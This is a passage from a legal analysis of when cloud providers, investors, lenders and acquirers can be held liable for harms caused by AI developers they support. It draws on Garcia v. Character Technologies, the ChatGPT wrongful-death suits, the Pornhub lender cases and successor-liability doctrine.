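A partner is liable for aiding a harm only if its help contributed to that harm. The $2.7 billion deal came five months after Sewell died, so the payment could not have kept the app running while he used it. The deal could still be evidence of how close the two companies had been. It would matter more if Google had promised a similar deal earlier, because the promise could have encouraged the founders.

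Garcia alleged that the founders set up Character Technologies to bypass Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, and later returned to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company." If Google was part of such a plan from the start, the founders could have expected the deal as a reward. But if the companies first discussed the deal in 2024, it is weak evidence of what Google intended in 2023.

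The cloud agreement is the clearest example of help that came early enough that it could have contributed to Sewell's death. It began about a month after he started using the app and was in place for the last nine months of his life. But Character.AI had already been on the web for months when the agreement began, which casts some doubt on the allegation that the app would not have been a product without Google's processors. Google could have argued at trial that another provider would have supplied the same computers. Garcia could have answered that the app would not have grown so large, or become so engaging, without Google's.

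If the founders took technology from Google, it would have shaped the app from the first day. But Google would have developed most of it in 2021 or earlier, for a model it had refused to release. Aiding and abetting requires knowledge at the time of the help, so this help would not qualify unless Google already knew what the founders would do with the technology. The cloud agreement avoids this problem because it came after Google's research on LaMDA.

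### Were Google's services like Twitter's?

Google relied on *Taamneh*, in which Twitter escaped liability because ISIS had used its platform the same way everyone else did. Conway distinguished *Taamneh* on the grounds that only "highly sophisticated parties" could obtain Google's services and that Google had catered to Character Technologies' specific needs. She also pointed to how much Google had helped, for how long, and how close the companies were.

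NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two trade associations whose members include technology companies, filed a brief supporting Google. They argued that Google's cloud services were generally available to business customers, and that the "specific needs" in the ruling meant only that Character Technologies had chosen and configured tools from Google's public range, as any business customer does. If that is customization, they argued, the ruling also threatens Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, companies such as Cloudflare that speed up websites, and companies such as Stripe that process payments. None of them can check what every customer does, and they might respond to the ruling by refusing to serve customers with controversial products.

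The associations have a good point about configuration. A customer that picks processors from a price list is adapting the service to its own needs, and the provider may not know why it chose them. The fact that only sophisticated businesses buy such processors is also little evidence of the provider's part in the wrong, since a standard service can be expensive.

They are less convincing when applied to the whole relationship. Google also held a convertible note in Character Technologies, had employed its founders, and had allegedly contributed technology to the app. A payment processor with thousands of customers has no such history with any one of them. A provider that really cannot see how customers use its services does not have actual knowledge of their wrongs, however helpful its services are.

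Conway's reasoning about knowledge may be the greater threat to companies that both rent out computers and study AI safety. Many large cloud providers publish research on the dangers of language models. If a company's research on its own models is enough to make it plausible that the company knew of a defect in a customer's product, people injured by other developers' models could make the same allegation. The provider might win at trial but would first have to hand over its internal documents.

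### No appeal and no trial

Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. Federal law allows an appeal before a case ends if the ruling depends on an important and debatable question of law and a quick answer could end the case sooner. The trade associations supported the request, arguing that the whole claim depended on a single question about cloud services. Conway refused in July 2025, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). She reasoned that the case would continue even if an appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations, not just a point of law.

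The parties settled in January 2026, before any court ruled on the merits or a jury decided what Google knew. No appeals court decided whether Conway had applied *Taamneh* correctly, and other judges do not have to follow her decision.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law see the ruling as "a path forward" for claims against large companies that provide money and digital infrastructure for harmful products. That is fair if it means such claims can get past a motion to dismiss, after which claimants can usually demand a partner's internal documents.

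### The Adams estate's claim against Microsoft

A suit filed in San Francisco on December 11, 2025 makes a more direct allegation about what a partner knew. Fortune (2025) reported that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. The defendants include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI employees and investors (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025).

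The estate does not name the investors. California allows claimants to sue defendants they cannot yet identify and add their names later, which gives the estate time to learn who had relevant information. The estate will still have to show what each investor did and knew.

*OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son* (Kang, 2025) reports the allegation that Microsoft approved an unsafe updated version of ChatGPT. The estate says Microsoft knew that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing of that version, GPT-4o. Unlike Garcia, the estate does not have to infer Microsoft's knowledge from research on a different model, because its allegation concerns the tests of the model Soelberg used and Microsoft's own part in approving it.

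Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another lawsuit over GPT-4o, was filed by a Canadian woman after her daughter's death. It describes OpenAI's operations as "powered by" Microsoft. That phrase refers to Microsoft's help, but on its own it would not show that Microsoft knew anything about the tests.

### What a joint review board could prove

OpenAI and Microsoft have had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews models before release. If the board reviewed GPT-4o, its records could be direct evidence of what Microsoft knew.

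The estate's lawyers would first look for the papers OpenAI gave to the board. If these included the shortened test schedule, Microsoft's members received it, and their knowledge would normally count as Microsoft's. A promise of secrecy to OpenAI is unlikely to prevent this, because Microsoft chose the members to review the model on its behalf.

A vote to approve a release would also help prove assistance, because approval is an act rather than a failure to stop someone else. How much the vote contributed depends on the board's powers. If the board could only give advice, OpenAI might have released the model anyway.

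Members of a review board are there to ask for test results, so they would find it hard to explain why they hadn't seen any. If a member never asked, a court might be more willing than usual to find willful blindness, meaning that the member deliberately avoided learning the results.

The same records could clear Microsoft if they show that OpenAI's staff told the board the tests were complete, or that the members discussed the shorter program and honestly concluded it was adequate. In the second case, the members would have known about the schedule but not about any breach of duty. The minutes would be more reliable than witnesses' memories after two deaths and a lawsuit.

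Microsoft still had an observer on OpenAI's board when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but a board observer is less likely than a safety reviewer to have seen test results.

Even if the estate proved that Microsoft knew about the short tests, it would still have to prove causation. A full test program might not have covered long conversations with a user who had delusions. Soelberg spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o in the months before the deaths, according to *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a page by Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents his own estate. Those conversations probably took place long after the model's first release. If OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime, the estate would need to show that the fault was already there when Microsoft approved it, or that Microsoft knew about the later version.

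### Parallel suits in California

The Adams case is one of 13 suits over ChatGPT that a San Francisco judge ordered to proceed together on January 30, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that he also paused the suits until a trial judge could take over. That August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still settling which lawyers would lead the claimants' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the combined litigation as against both OpenAI and Microsoft.

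Soelberg's estate has separately sued OpenAI, Altman, and ten unidentified investors in federal court, but not Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court to leave the matter to the state judges handling the Adams case. On April 13, 2026, Chief Judge Seeborg refused because he doubted that the Adams case would resolve every issue in the federal one. He did not have to decide what an investor must know to be liable, but his ruling means two courts may now face that question over the same events.

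### The *New York Times* and Microsoft's supercomputer

Microsoft has had more success against claims that it helped OpenAI infringe copyright. The New York Times sued both companies in December 2023, alleging that Microsoft had "materially contributed" to OpenAI's copying of the newspaper's articles. The alleged help included a supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI to train its models. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reported that the trial court let the claim go ahead in April 2025. At that time, a claimant did not have to prove intent or even actual knowledge.

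In June 2026, three months after *Cox* made intent the test, The New York Times asked to rewrite its claim. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), it argued that Microsoft had actively encouraged the infringement and had provided services tailored to it. It alleged that these services went well beyond renting out computers, and that their "principal object" was to download copyrighted works, give OpenAI copies and use them for training. The newspaper said its evidence came from documents and testimony the companies had already produced, but the details are blacked out in the public version of the filing.

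Judge Stein refused the request on August 6, 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the newspaper had not shown good cause. Claimants could already allege encouragement or tailored services before *Cox*, and he thought adding these theories now would reopen the search for evidence about Microsoft's intent. He wrote that the case was at a "late stage," according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). The newspaper then dropped its contributory infringement claim against Microsoft, though the suit continues on other grounds.

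The court ruled on timing and did not decide whether the new claims would have succeeded. Its ruling still shows that people who sue a partner over unsafe AI may be too late to change their case if they allege only that the partner knew and a higher court later requires intent. It is safer to allege intent as well from the start, if they have the facts to support it.

### Customized for the customer or for the wrong

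A group of book authors refused to drop a similar claim. They allege that Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, designed and maintained a "bespoke" supercomputer for it, and would have learned through this technical work that OpenAI was training on pirated books. In a brief filed on September 4, 2026, Microsoft (2026) asked Judge Stein to dismiss the claim even if these allegations are true.

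Microsoft argued that customizing a computer for one customer, or for training language models, does not make it "tailored" to infringement. The same computer could have trained models on licensed books or on books whose copyright had expired, and the authors themselves say that OpenAI could have used such material. Microsoft also argued that continuing to provide technical help after learning of the infringement does not amount to encouraging it.

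Conway took nearly the opposite approach in *Garcia*. She thought it important that Google had adapted its services to Character Technologies, and did not ask whether those services were useful only for making a defective app. The table compares the two approaches, and its last example is invented.

| Kind of help | Aiding and abetting, on Conway's reasoning | Copyright after *Cox*, as Microsoft reads it |
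|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud services that the customer configures | Probably not substantial help. | Not enough for liability. |
| A computer system designed for one developer | May be substantial; the provider is liable if it also had actual knowledge of the wrong. | Not enough, because the system has lawful uses. |
| Technical support that continues after the provider learns of the wrong | May be substantial, and the provider now has the required knowledge. | Not enough without active encouragement. |
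| Software whose only use is to hide failed tests | Substantial, and its design is evidence of knowledge. | The equivalent would be a service useful only for infringement, which is enough. |

The two approaches differ most over the middle rows, where many of the large AI partnerships belong. If a partner's engineers work inside the developer, what they learn could expose the partner to liability on Conway's reasoning, while under the copyright rule the risk comes mainly from what they encourage.

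The evidence that the New York Times hoped would prove Microsoft's intent is still secret. On September 29, 2026, Bloomberg Industry Group, a legal and business publisher, asked the court to unseal the newspaper's proposed complaint and 15 exhibits. It argued that the public could not fully assess Judge Stein's ruling because the ruling cited blacked-out paragraphs. OpenAI had argued for secrecy because the material included contract prices with Microsoft and details of its models. Microsoft opposed Bloomberg's request but the news publishers did not, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026). The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-October.

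## Investors and lenders: what their own due diligence proves

An investor usually investigates a developer before paying anything and keeps a written record, whereas a cloud provider learns about a developer mainly by working with it. If the investor's record shows that the developer's safety tests were a sham and the investor pays anyway, its own due diligence can prove that it knew. A less careful investor would have no such record. In the litigation over Pornhub, claimants have tried to use due diligence this way against two hedge fund groups and the card company Visa.

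### The lenders behind Pornhub

Serena Fleites sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in 2021. A sexually explicit video of her, made when she was 13, was posted on Pornhub in 2014 without her consent. She alleges that MindGeek took weeks to remove it, let copies reappear, and earned advertising revenue from them. According to her complaint, MindGeek had at most 30 moderators and paid them bonuses for approving videos. In 2024 she added as defendants the hedge funds Colbeck and Redwood, whose lending groups had provided MindGeek with hundreds of millions of dollars.

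Judge Hsu summarized the case against the funds in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order re Colbeck and Redwood Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Both funds allegedly learned from their due diligence that illegal content was rampant and that MindGeek deliberately did little to moderate it. After lending, they received detailed reports on the business and its legal risks. They charged more than 20% interest even though the whole business secured the loans, allegedly because MindGeek could hardly borrow elsewhere. The table shows how the allegations against each fund differed and how the funds replied in Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds’ Pornhub Loans Aided Sex Abuse, Suit Says*.

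| | Colbeck | Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Role | It organized and led the lending groups of 2011 and 2013. | It was a large lender in both groups, then pushed Colbeck out and took the lead in 2018. |
| Alleged conduct beyond lending | Its founders directed MindGeek's expansion under a consulting agreement. | After a *New York Times* exposé in 2020, it demanded higher interest and faster repayment but left the managers in place. |
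| Reply | It was one of nearly 100 lenders, more than a decade ago. | It had no control over MindGeek, and it sold its position soon after learning of the allegations in 2020. |

### Why the lenders won

The funds argued that their loans were too remote from Fleites's injuries for a federal court to hear the case. Hsu disagreed, because they had allegedly supplied MindGeek with capital it could not get elsewhere, knowing how the company made its money. He still dismissed every claim against them in September 2025, but allowed Fleites to file a new complaint.

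Her claim under section 1595, the trafficking statute with a "should have known" standard, failed mainly because the funds had no relationship with the traffickers. Hsu treated the people who uploaded the videos as the traffickers and MindGeek as, at most, a company that profited from them. The funds were therefore one step further from the trafficking than Salesforce, whose customer Backpage was itself accused of trafficking.

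This argument would seldom help an AI developer's investors, because they deal directly with the company that skipped the tests. It might help them if the primary wrongdoer were one of the developer's customers, such as a criminal who used the model to commit fraud.

Fleites also argued that the loan terms gave the funds control over nearly everything MindGeek did. Hsu compared the funds with hotel companies that other courts had allowed trafficking victims to sue. One of those companies allegedly controlled its branded hotels down to the temperature of the coffee. Colbeck and Redwood had extensive rights, but Fleites had not shown that they used those rights to run the business. By that reasoning, an investor that can veto a developer's budget does not control its safety testing until it uses the veto.

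Fleites's remaining federal claim was for conspiracy. Since 2023, section 1595 has expressly covered anyone who "conspires to benefit" from a trafficking venture. Conspirators must agree on an unlawful aim, but a person can aid and abet a wrong without agreeing to anything. Hsu held that a conspiracy claim under the statute requires actual knowledge, an agreement and an intent to further the wrong, and he found none of them in the complaint.

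On knowledge, he thought Fleites had made only general assertions that sophisticated lenders "should have known" of red flags. The due diligence that was supposed to prove the funds' guilt had become part of their defense, because Redwood could point to independent audits it had obtained before lending. Those audits concluded that MindGeek had "best-in-class" compliance procedures and reviewed every video that users uploaded.

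Hsu's use of these documents is open to criticism. When the funds first cited the loan agreements, which required MindGeek to obey the law, he said he could not weigh competing accounts of the facts on a motion to dismiss. Later in the same ruling, he relied on those agreements and the audits to find a conspiracy implausible. A favorable audit is good evidence of what a lender believed unless the lender's other records contradict it, but at this stage the lender can choose which records to show the judge, and claimants usually cannot yet demand the rest.

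Timing also helped Colbeck more than Redwood. Colbeck's loans ended in 2018, before PayPal stopped serving MindGeek in 2019 and before the *New York Times* published its exposé. Redwood was still a lender when the exposé appeared. Hsu's discussion of knowledge does not separately address the allegation that Redwood then renegotiated its loan on better terms.

### Fixed interest and shares

Hsu thought an agreement was unlikely because the funds earned a fixed rate of interest regardless of how many people visited Pornhub, so they had no reason to risk repayment by encouraging crime. Redwood added that if it was liable, so were MindGeek's 124 other lenders, its landlord and its payroll provider.

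The argument about interest has some force, but a fixed-rate lender still needs its borrower to earn enough to repay. Hsu had already accepted, on the preliminary point, that MindGeek was partly motivated by the need to pay off its debt. If illegal content brought in the necessary revenue, the lenders benefited from it up to the amount they were owed, though they had no share in any further growth.

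Most investors in AI developers do have such a share. An early launch may greatly increase the value of a venture fund's stock or convertible notes, so these investors could not say, as Redwood did, that they had nothing to gain from the wrong. But every shareholder wants the company to grow, and that does not show that an investor wanted it to deceive its customers.

### Colbeck's consulting agreement

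Fleites filed a new complaint that put more emphasis on Colbeck's consulting agreement. She alleged that under the agreement, Colbeck's founders had personally directed MindGeek's plan to grow by accepting unrestricted content. According to the complaint, they chose companies for MindGeek to buy, met with them in Montreal and London, and negotiated the terms.

Judge Hsu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claims against Colbeck for good on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Fleites had earlier alleged that MindGeek's three owners personally controlled its policies, and Hsu would not let her contradict that. He also wanted specific facts about how the agreement had given Colbeck control. He noted that she had not identified any report or message from which Colbeck would have learned of the alleged conspiracy.

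He also quoted an Ohio ruling that a lender's due diligence "cannot, and should not, be enough" to show that it joined a conspiracy. This is sensible, since almost every serious lender investigates a borrower, and treating the investigation itself as evidence of guilt would protect only careless lenders. But the ruling does not stop a plaintiff from using what the investigation found. A memo informing Colbeck's managers that MindGeek knowingly kept illegal videos online would have supplied the specific evidence that Hsu said was missing, though Fleites would still have had to prove an agreement.

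Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reported that Hsu separately dismissed the claims against the hedge fund lenders, including Redwood, on July 9, the same day he ruled on Visa. The plaintiffs said they would appeal, according to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*.

### Visa knew more, and allegedly gave advice

Visa processed payments for MindGeek's subscription sites. In 2022 an earlier judge, Cormac Carney, let a conspiracy claim against Visa proceed because it had kept MindGeek as a customer while allegedly knowing that MindGeek made money from child sexual abuse material (Fortune, 2022). In *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity*, Visa's chief executive, Kelly (2022), said the company strongly disagreed.

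Hsu, who took over the case, thought Carney had required too little. He reasoned that if knowingly providing a useful service were enough for conspiracy, claimants would no longer have to prove an agreement separately. He dismissed the claims against Visa in September 2025 because Fleites had not plausibly alleged an agreement or a shared unlawful purpose. Unlike the hedge funds, Visa did not win on knowledge. According to Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, Hsu found it plausible that Visa knew of serious misconduct from its due diligence, public scrutiny and reports by campaigners.

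Visa and the funds had both allegedly investigated MindGeek, so the investigations alone do not explain why only Visa's knowledge was plausible. Campaigners had also written to Visa, and it had publicly answered their concerns. Claimants can often find such letters and replies without access to the defendant's files. Someone who wants an AI developer's investors to know about skipped tests could therefore write to them and keep a copy.

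Fleites's new complaint added the missing allegation that Visa had agreed to help MindGeek make illegal conduct on its sites less visible. Visa and its member banks had allegedly suggested changes to words associated with illegal content and lifted payment restrictions despite clear signs of trafficking. According to Riverfront Times, Hsu let the claim continue on the ground that Visa had "provided business advice to that merchant on how it might avoid regulatory scrutiny."

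The federal trafficking claim and a claim under California's unfair competition law survived, but Hsu dismissed a civil conspiracy claim for good, according to Payments Dive. Later that month he refused to penalize the plaintiffs' lawyers for allegations that Visa called baseless. But Fleites still has to prove that Visa gave the advice and meant it to hide crimes. A payment company may have innocent reasons to tell a merchant which words break its rules, and the merchant could respond by removing the videos rather than just the words.

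An AI investor often gives similar advice. It might tell a developer to describe failed tests more carefully in a report to customers. That is harmless if the new wording is more accurate. If the investor knows the tests failed and suggests wording that hides the failures, the investor has helped with the deception itself, and the email containing the suggestion would be evidence of both knowledge and assistance.

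### Owners who kept control

Private equity firms buy companies to run them, so they cannot easily describe themselves as passive lenders. Some have paid to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. The Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge.

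In July 2021 the investment firm Ancor Holdings agreed to pay about $1.8 million to settle claims over a brain-wave testing company that had allegedly paid doctors kickbacks for referrals. According to the Justice Department, Ancor learned of the kickbacks from its own due diligence and let them continue after it agreed to manage the company. No court decided whether that was true, but the government treated Ancor's due diligence as evidence that it knew about the kickbacks.

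H.I.G. Capital, a larger firm, paid nearly $20 million that October to settle a case over South Bay Mental Health Center, a chain of clinics in Massachusetts. The clinics had allegedly billed the state's Medicaid program for treatment by unqualified and unsupervised staff. H.I.G.'s people held a majority of the board seats. Before the settlement, a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case against H.I.G., reasoning that it had the power to correct the violations and had not done so.

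The contrast with Colbeck is partly one of control, since H.I.G. could direct the clinics while Colbeck had a lender's rights. The law also differed, because Fleites's conspiracy claim required actual knowledge and an agreement, and the False Claims Act requires neither. If Colbeck had faced the lower standard, the alleged red flags would have mattered more.

The Act could apply to AI directly. Suppose a developer sells a model to a federal agency and falsely certifies that it completed eight weeks of safety tests. An owner that controlled the developer, learned that the certification was false and let the developer keep invoicing the agency could face a similar suit. An investor without a say in the sale would be harder to sue, because the government must show that the investor caused the false claim.

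### What careful investors can miss

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers sued several of its venture investors for aiding the fraud. The customers argued that firms that had examined FTX before investing must have discovered that it was misusing customers' money. Sequoia Capital, which lost about $214 million, had told its own investors that it ran a "rigorous diligence process."

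That statement proves less than the customers wanted. A rigorous process can still fail if the company lies. In 2023 a criminal jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of conspiring to defraud its investors as well as its customers. Someone deceived about where the money went does not have actual knowledge of the fraud. The investors could more easily have noticed that a company worth billions had very weak financial controls, but that is a red flag rather than actual knowledge of the fraud. Similarly, an investor may notice that an AI developer has no head of safety without knowing that it has invented its test results.

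Banks have benefited from the same distinction. One example is the Eleventh Circuit's red-flags ruling, which Judge Conway cited in *Garcia*. In *Kemper v. Deutsche Bank*, which Hsu cited, the Seventh Circuit rejected a conspiracy claim against a bank that had processed transactions for entities linked to terrorism. The claimant had not alleged that the bank "cared how its customers obtained or spent the funds."

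Due diligence makes it harder for an investor than for most banks to deny knowledge. A bank's software may flag thousands of transactions that no employee ever considers together. An investor pays people to study one company and reach a conclusion, often in a memo to the committee that approves the deal. If they conclude that the developer's safety claims are false, the investor can hardly say that it had only scattered warnings.

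### Musk v. OpenAI: when the main claim comes too late

Elon Musk's case against Microsoft might have shown how a jury judges what a major AI investor knew. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose by turning it into a moneymaking business, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting that breach. He sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, to be paid to an OpenAI nonprofit, according to DW.

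After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. It stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

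Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jury therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The verdict doesn't establish that Microsoft did not know, or that an investor of its size need not ask. The case does show that when a claim against the developer is filed too late, the claim against its partner can fail too. People injured by an AI model may not learn until much later that the developer skipped its tests, so it matters whether the time limit runs from the injury or from the discovery of its cause.

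### Three funders read the same memo

Across these cases, knowledge alone has rarely been enough to make a financier pay. Both versions of the complaint alleged that Visa knew of misconduct, but the claim survived only after Fleites added the allegation about the advice. Ancor and H.I.G. allegedly knew of violations at companies they managed or controlled. Renewed funding is harder to judge. Redwood won even though it increased its lending in 2018, but the claim against it required Fleites to prove a conspiracy. In an aiding and abetting claim, a new payment could count as substantial assistance without an agreement, provided the investor already knew of the wrong.

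Suppose the invented AI developer advertises eight weeks of safety tests, stops after two and hides the failures. Three funders each read an internal memo describing all of this, then give the developer money. The developer sells the model, and customers who relied on the advertisement suffer losses.

**A passive fund** buys 1% of the shares in a large funding round. It had read the memo, so it had actual knowledge of the deception, and the dispute would be about whether it assisted. Its money was a small part of the total, and the launch would probably have gone ahead without it. Under *Taamneh*, help this slight requires stronger evidence that the fund wanted the deception to succeed. The fund would have a better defense if it had read the memo only after paying, because keeping its shares gives the developer no new help. Buying more in the next round would weaken that defense.

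The fund might also read the memo after signing the investment agreement but before the money is due. It could then argue that it paid only because it had promised to. That argument is weak if the contract lets the fund refuse to pay when the developer's statements prove false, as investment agreements commonly do.

**A lead investor** negotiates the terms of the round and takes a board seat. Other funds may rely on its due diligence, so its decision to invest can bring in much more than its own money, which makes substantial assistance easier to show. Its director will also keep receiving information about the company after the deal closes. A director's duty of confidentiality might normally keep that information from counting as the fund's knowledge. But in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as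 a director who is understood to represent it.

With one board seat, the lead investor lacks the power H.I.G. had to correct violations. The investor would be more exposed to liability if it used a budget veto to cut the tests, or advised the developer to leave the failures out of the advertisement. If a director objects to the advertisement and votes against the release, that is good evidence that the investor did not want the deception. But the minutes recording the objection would also prove what the director knew, and a claimant will quote them if the investor then makes another payment for the launch.

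**A philanthropic funder** makes a grant and expects no profit. That could be a complete defense under a law modeled on section 1595, which requires the defendant to knowingly benefit from the venture. Aiding and abetting doesn't require a benefit. The lack of a profit motive makes it less likely that the funder wanted customers deceived, but a funder can be strongly committed to a developer's success for other reasons.

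The purpose of the grant matters more. Money for the developer's general budget helps pay for the launch. A grant that can be spent only on finishing the tests does not obviously assist the deception, although it might free other money for marketing. Foundations also tend to keep good records. US tax law requires private foundations to investigate many recipients that are not public charities before giving them money, and to collect reports on how they spend it. These checks cover how the money is used, not product safety, but a foundation that employs AI specialists may realize from a progress report that the tests never happened. If it then renews an unrestricted grant, it is giving new help with that knowledge.

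## Acquirers: inherited liability and knowledge gained before closing

Investors and cloud providers are usually liable only for their own part in a developer's wrong. A company that buys the developer may also take on its existing liabilities, including those to people harmed before the purchase. This successor liability does not depend on what the buyer knew, so even a thorough investigation before closing would not remove it.

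Suppose the hypothetical developer releases its undertested model and users are injured. A technology company's lawyers read the memo listing the failures that nobody fixed, and the company then buys the developer. Whether the injured users can collect from the buyer depends first on how the purchase is structured.

### Merger, shares or assets

If a developer merges directly into its buyer, the buyer takes on the developer's liabilities, and users injured by the developer's model could sue the buyer as if it had released the model itself. Many buyers avoid this by buying the developer's shares or merging it with a new subsidiary. The developer's liabilities then stay in the subsidiary. A large judgment could make the purchase worthless, but limited liability normally protects the buyer's other assets.

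A buyer can also purchase only the assets, such as the model, the code and the customer contracts. Under the general American rule, the seller keeps its debts. The seller also receives the sale price, so in principle it can still pay injured users. But sellers often distribute the money to their shareholders and dissolve, so courts make exceptions to the rule. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of product liability law, recognizes the first four exceptions in the table, and some states add the fifth.

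| Exception | What the claimant must show | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agreed to take on the liability, in words or by its conduct. | The contract transfers "all obligations arising from the model." |
| Fraud | The sale was meant to put assets out of claimants' reach. | After the first lawsuits, the developer sells its model cheaply to a friendly company. |
| De facto merger | The deal had the effect of a merger, whatever the contract called it. | The buyer pays in its own shares and keeps the staff and managers, and the developer dissolves. |
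| Mere continuation | The buyer is really the old company under a new name. | The developer's owners form a new company, move the model into it and close the old one. |
| Product line | The buyer continues the same line of products, and the sale left injured people with no real remedy against the seller. | The buyer keeps selling the model under its old name after the developer has dissolved. |

The product-line rule comes from *Ray v. Alad Corp.*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1977. Ray fell from a defective ladder whose manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer was making the same ladders under the same name. The court held the buyer liable because the sale had effectively destroyed Ray's remedy, the buyer could spread the cost of such injuries across its customers, and it was profiting from the old company's reputation. New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington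 have adopted versions of the rule, but Florida and New York have rejected it. A claimant would also have to persuade the court that an AI model is a "product."

Of the five exceptions, only fraud depends much on what the buyer knew. A buyer that paid a fair price in good faith can usually keep what it bought, but a buyer that helped design the sale to defeat the injured users' claims did not act in good faith.

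### What the memo changes

A buyer that reads the memo before closing can lower its offer, demand repairs, or require the seller to cover future claims. Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* (2026) warns that such contract terms do not always protect a buyer from government enforcement. These terms also do not stop injured people from suing a buyer that is liable to them.

A buyer that knows about a problem before closing can lose some of its protection against it. Under New York law, if the seller discloses that a promise in the contract is untrue and the buyer closes anyway, the buyer may lose the right to sue over that promise unless it expressly reserves that right. Insurance covering breaches of such promises usually excludes problems the buyer's deal team already knew about. A buyer that discovers safety failures before closing should therefore negotiate specific protection against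 them instead of relying on a general promise that the model is safe.

The memo could also expose the buyer to punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and often require proof of conscious disregard for safety. After a merger, proof of the developer's state of mind may be enough. In *Celotex Corp. v. Pickett* (1986), the Florida Supreme Court allowed punitive damages against a company for the reckless conduct of an asbestos manufacturer that had merged into it. If the buyer purchased only assets, evidence of what the buyer itself knew and did would strengthen a claimant's case.

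Even a buyer that inherits no liability may have to warn the developer's earlier customers. Under the 1998 Restatement, this duty can arise if the buyer agrees to maintain the old product or has a similar relationship with those customers that may benefit the buyer financially. The buyer must also know, or reasonably be expected to know, of a substantial risk. The customers must be identifiable and probably unaware of the danger, the buyer must be able to send them a warning they can act on, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. A buyer that takes over an AI developer's subscriptions could easily meet these conditions, because it has the users' email addresses, earns money from them every month, and would be shown to have known of the risk by any memo it received describing it.

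For injuries after closing, a buyer that keeps the model running is responsible for its own conduct. It might reasonably need some time to test the model if it had no warning, but if its lawyers had read a memo about the danger before closing, it would find it hard to explain why it left the model unchanged on the first day. If it bought the developer as a subsidiary, a claimant would still have to show that the parent company took part in the decision to keep running the model unchanged.

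### Taking the people and leaving the company

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company pays to license a developer's technology and hires its key staff. This gives the company much of what it would want from an acquisition without making it the developer's owner. The developer continues to exist, with its remaining products, employees and debts. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) describes such deals as an increasingly common way for large technology companies to obtain scarce AI talent, often without triggering a formal merger review.

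Google's August 2024 deal with Character Technologies followed this pattern. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company." Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated that allegation as relevant to whether the founders could be sued in Florida, and gave the parties time to gather evidence on that question. The case settled without a ruling on whether Google had inherited any liability.

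Garcia would have had difficulty arguing that Google inherited Character Technologies' liability. Google paid for a license and did not take over the app. Character Technologies survived, so Garcia could sue it directly. A de facto merger normally requires the seller's shareholders to become shareholders of the buyer and the seller to close down. Florida does not accept the product-line rule, and even in California, which does, Google could have argued that Character Technologies was still running the product.

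Whether the remaining company is a "shell" would matter more if it could not pay the claims against it. Suppose a developer receives $2 billion for a license, distributes all of it to its investors and departing founders, and keeps only an app with a growing number of injured users. The users might recover some of the money from the investors and founders under laws that cancel transfers that leave a company unable to pay its creditors. They would have more trouble recovering money from the licensee if it had paid a fair price in good faith.

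A licensee that hires the developer's staff can still gain knowledge through them. The engineers may remember which tests failed, and what they know may count as the licensee's knowledge unless they owe the developer secrecy. That knowledge does not make the licensee liable for the developer's faults. But if the licensee also rents computers to the developer and continues to do so after hiring them, it is giving new help to a product whose flaws its own staff may understand better than anyone left at the developer.

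### Nvidia, Groq and the regulators

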